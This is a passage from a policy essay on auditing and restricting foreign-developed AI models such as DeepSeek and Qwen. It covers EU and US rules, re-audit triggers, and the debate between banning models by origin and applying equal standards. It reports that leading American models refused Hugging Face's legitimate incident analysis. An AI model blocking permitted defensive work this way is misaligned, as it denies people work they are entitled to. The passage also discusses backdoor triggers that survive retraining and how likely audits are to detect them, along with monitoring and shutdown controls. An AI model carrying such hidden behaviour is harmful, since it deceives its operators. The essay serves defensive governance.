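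The EU therefore postponed the duties through an amending law that took effect in July 2026. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and infrastructure, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other regulated products. Until then, a European hospital has device law and a bank has financial rules, but neither has a finished AI standard to check a model against.

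Even after those dates, outside auditors will not examine every high-risk system. A company that supplies a credit score will generally assess its own system, while a medical device will need to be assessed by a certification company. A European bank that built a credit score on Qwen would generally count as the provider, so it would be responsible for the documentation, and no other developer would be obliged to write it. The bank could describe its own fine-tuning data in detail, but not the data Alibaba had used to train Qwen.

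### When an audit expires

Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to state the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when an important one stops being true, which they warn can happen within days or weeks. They base the frequency of checks on how fast things change, with a deep review of governance once or twice a year, extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents, and continuous automated checks of a service's behaviour and settings. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends an independent audit at least once a year and after significant changes such as retraining or a new use. Under the EU's AI Act, certificates from outside bodies can last four or five years, but a substantial modification requires a fresh assessment.

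Some findings about a downloaded model go out of date even though its file never changes by itself. An error rate measured on loan files should hold as long as the loan files and the system stay much the same. But a finding that no known attack hijacks the model may stop being true as soon as somebody publishes a new attack. The table gives a reasonable rule for what to repeat after each kind of change.

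| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New weights, including fine-tuning and heavier compression | All tests of the model |
| New instructions, filters or document-search software | Tests of the whole system |
| A new tool or permission, such as sending email | Hijacking tests and checks on the model's limits |
| A new use, or a new group of customers or patients | Validation on data from that use |
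| A move to another host | Identity tests and privacy checks |
| A newly published attack | That attack and variations on it |
| A new licence, owner or government restriction | The legal review and the exit test |

The operator can save work by running the old and new versions on the same cases and reviewing only those where the results differ. Suppose the new summariser leaves out a required fact in 12 loan files where the old one included it, and the reverse happens in 3. If the versions were equally good, each of these 15 differences would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time. The bank would have good reason to keep the old version. If the model is hosted, the bank should save the old version's answers, because the host may retire that version.

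### Existing bans and their scope

The Department of Homeland Security's order against DeepSeek is the most detailed American ban. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that the order is dated 24 July 2026 and that the public notice did not come out until October. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates the secretary's letter to 26 June. Civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have. National security systems fall under other authorities.

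The secretary will review the order every year, and agencies can request exceptions. According to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026), requests were due within 60 days of the order's issue. The deadline, counted from 24 July, was 22 September, four weeks before the notice appeared in the Federal Register.

The order also covers other companies' software. *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (Legal 500, 2026) quotes the order, which removes "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". Contractors whose agreements include the relevant clause must make a reasonable inquiry, including among subcontractors, and report any such product within three business days of identifying it. A bank that issues payment cards for a civilian agency could need an accurate bill of materials quickly.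 It is unclear whether the wording covers a model like CTGT's, which was trained on DeepSeek's answers but contains none of its weights.

Most of the department's stated reasons concern DeepSeek's own service. They include its servers in China, Chinese law on access to company data, the personal information it collects when users open accounts, and serious flaws in its iPhone app. These reasons don't apply to a copy of the weights that an agency runs on its own isolated server. The department also said that the models themselves may contain malware or other weaknesses, but the research it cited for this was about the app. CyberScoop notes that some of the privacy concerns could apply to American models.

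Other restrictions vary in scope. The Department of War and some other agencies have barred all Chinese models from government systems, Help Net Security reports. Virginia's February 2025 order covers DeepSeek on state devices and networks, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek*. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes a state order that bars anyone from using DeepSeek over state wireless networks, so it would cover even a visitor using a private phone. Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025, and Italy's data-protection authority acted against DeepSeek over its handling of Italians' data. China also excludes foreign models, and no leading American model has the approval it needs to serve the Chinese public.

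These American bans don't stop a private bank from using Qwen for its own business. In *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), the House Select Committee on the CCP quotes its chairman, John Moolenaar, on the proposed No Adversarial AI Act, which would extend the federal ban to all models from "foreign adversary" countries. The bill also covers only federal systems, so it wouldn't stop the bank either. The November report by Moolenaar's committee and the House Homeland Security Committee goes further. According to Yeni Şafak, it recommends banning Chinese models in federal contract work, ending their purchase with federal cybersecurity grants, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The US government counts both banking and healthcare as critical infrastructure, so the last recommendation could affect the bank and an American hospital.

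### The case for exclusion by origin

Booz Allen wants the US government to block Chinese and other untrusted models by default in government and critical infrastructure. The two House committees hold a similar view. They argue that a Chinese model could do harm that tests can't detect, that removing it later would be costly, and that its developer must obey Chinese law.

The point about undetectable harm is a serious one, and a little probability shows why. Let $q$ be the chance, before any audit, that a model contains a planted trigger, and let $d$ be the chance that an audit would find it. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the chance that a model with a clean result still has a trigger is

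$$\Pr(\text{trigger}\mid\text{clean audit}) = \frac{q(1-d)}{1-qd}$$

If the chance $q$ that a model contains a hidden trigger is 1% before an audit, and the audit's chance $d$ of finding a trigger is 90%, a clean result lowers the chance that the model contains one to 0.1%. If $d$ is only 10%, that chance is still 0.9%. Nobody knows $d$ for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, and results on smaller models give little reason to assume it is high. So people who start with different suspicions about Beijing will still disagree after a clean audit, and it is reasonable to consider the developer's government when estimating $q$.

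That doesn't make a ban the right response. As Uren points out, any AI system may hide risks. The benefit of a ban also depends on what an undetected trigger could do, which an operator can limit.

The argument about removal costs relies on past experience with hardware. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee compare AI models with Huawei's equipment and with drones from the Chinese company DJI, which farmers, police and infrastructure operators were using widely before Washington restricted new drone models in December 2025. DoorDash's estimates suggest that most AI models would be easier to replace than equipment on towers. Booz Allen says acting now would cost far less than removing the models later, but this is true only if the models eventually have to be removed, which the two sides dispute.

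Excluding foreign models can be expensive. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites the committees' finding that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through an API, though the committees didn't assess the cost of running open models in-house. A ban can also take a useful tool away from defenders. Uren's example is Hugging Face's response to the break-in by OpenAI's agents. The company wanted to use AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the leading American ones blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and finished in hours what would usually take days, without sending sensitive data to anyone.

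Chinese law is a strong reason to avoid a service that runs in China, but a weaker reason to avoid model weights that a bank has already downloaded. The law could have influenced their training, but it gives nobody access to the bank's copy.

The committees also warn that anyone can strip the safeguards from a powerful Chinese model with a few thousand dollars of computing, but a ban on the bank's own use would not protect it from people who do this.

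Several supporters of exclusion would benefit from it, including Booz Allen, which sells AI evaluations. Uren cites an Axios report in which a source close to the Trump administration said leading American laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. The committees' argument about hidden triggers deserves an answer regardless of who profits from it, but a regulator should want independent figures on the costs.

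### The case for equal standards

Uren opposes an outright ban on foreign open-weight models and would apply the same scrutiny to every model. Equal standards also catch bad domestic models. In Booz Allen's own test, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 wrote code with fewer vulnerabilities than the American model did, so a rule based on origin would have excluded the model that did better.

The same standard can lead to different decisions. Suppose that for any model that approves payments, a regulator requires someone who knows how it was trained to answer questions under penalty of law. An American developer could meet this requirement in the United States, but DeepSeek probably couldn't. The rule would exclude DeepSeek because the regulator couldn't get answers about its training, and DeepSeek could qualify if it accepted inspection. A European regulator could apply the same rule to American developers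 and also require that the service stay available despite an order from the developer's government. Anthropic's Fable 5 would have failed that requirement in June 2026.

Equal treatment is unrealistic if it means ignoring motive. A government in conflict with the operator's country has more reason to tamper with a grid model than an ally does, and testing both models identically doesn't change that. The standard could account for this by requiring stronger limits on the system where the motive is stronger, without assuming that the developer is guilty.

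### Restricted use, retraining and monitoring

DoorDash told the House committees that it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and relies on overlapping safeguards, which Uren finds reassuring. This approach resembles the "compensating controls" that the Financial Stability Board suggests for banks and Banerjee and Aarne's advice to treat every model as possibly compromised. All three are ways to limit the damage if an audit misses something.

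Retraining is the least dependable part of this approach because planted behaviour can survive it. Monitoring is more useful, provided someone has the authority and a tested procedure to switch the model off.

Limits on a model's tools work best against harm that requires an action, such as sending data out or moving money. They do less to prevent subtle influence. If a summariser leaves out certain borrowers' debts, isolating it from the internet makes no difference, and the bank has to rely on its credit officers to notice. Restrictions also tend to loosen. After a year without problems, a manager may let a drafting assistant send its own emails, and it may not occur to anyone that this new use should reopen the audit.

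Exclusion makes most sense where the damage would be severe, hard to notice and hard to reverse, and where a comparable model exists whose developer is subject to the operator's courts. A foreign model with direct control of circuit breakers would meet those conditions. The bank's summariser wouldn't, because an officer makes each decision and the loss from one bad loan is limited. The bank could permit it only to summarise and bar it from recommending decisions. If the foreign vendor of the credit score refused to describe the training population, that would be enough reason to reject the score, as it would be with a domestic vendor.

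The grid operator could reasonably use its Chinese forecasting model if it holds extra reserve and keeps the simple formula as a fallback. But if Congress adopted the House committees' recommendations, the operator might have to remove the model at short notice, however well it had performed. It should therefore test a domestic replacement on the same cold spells before it relies on the Chinese model.
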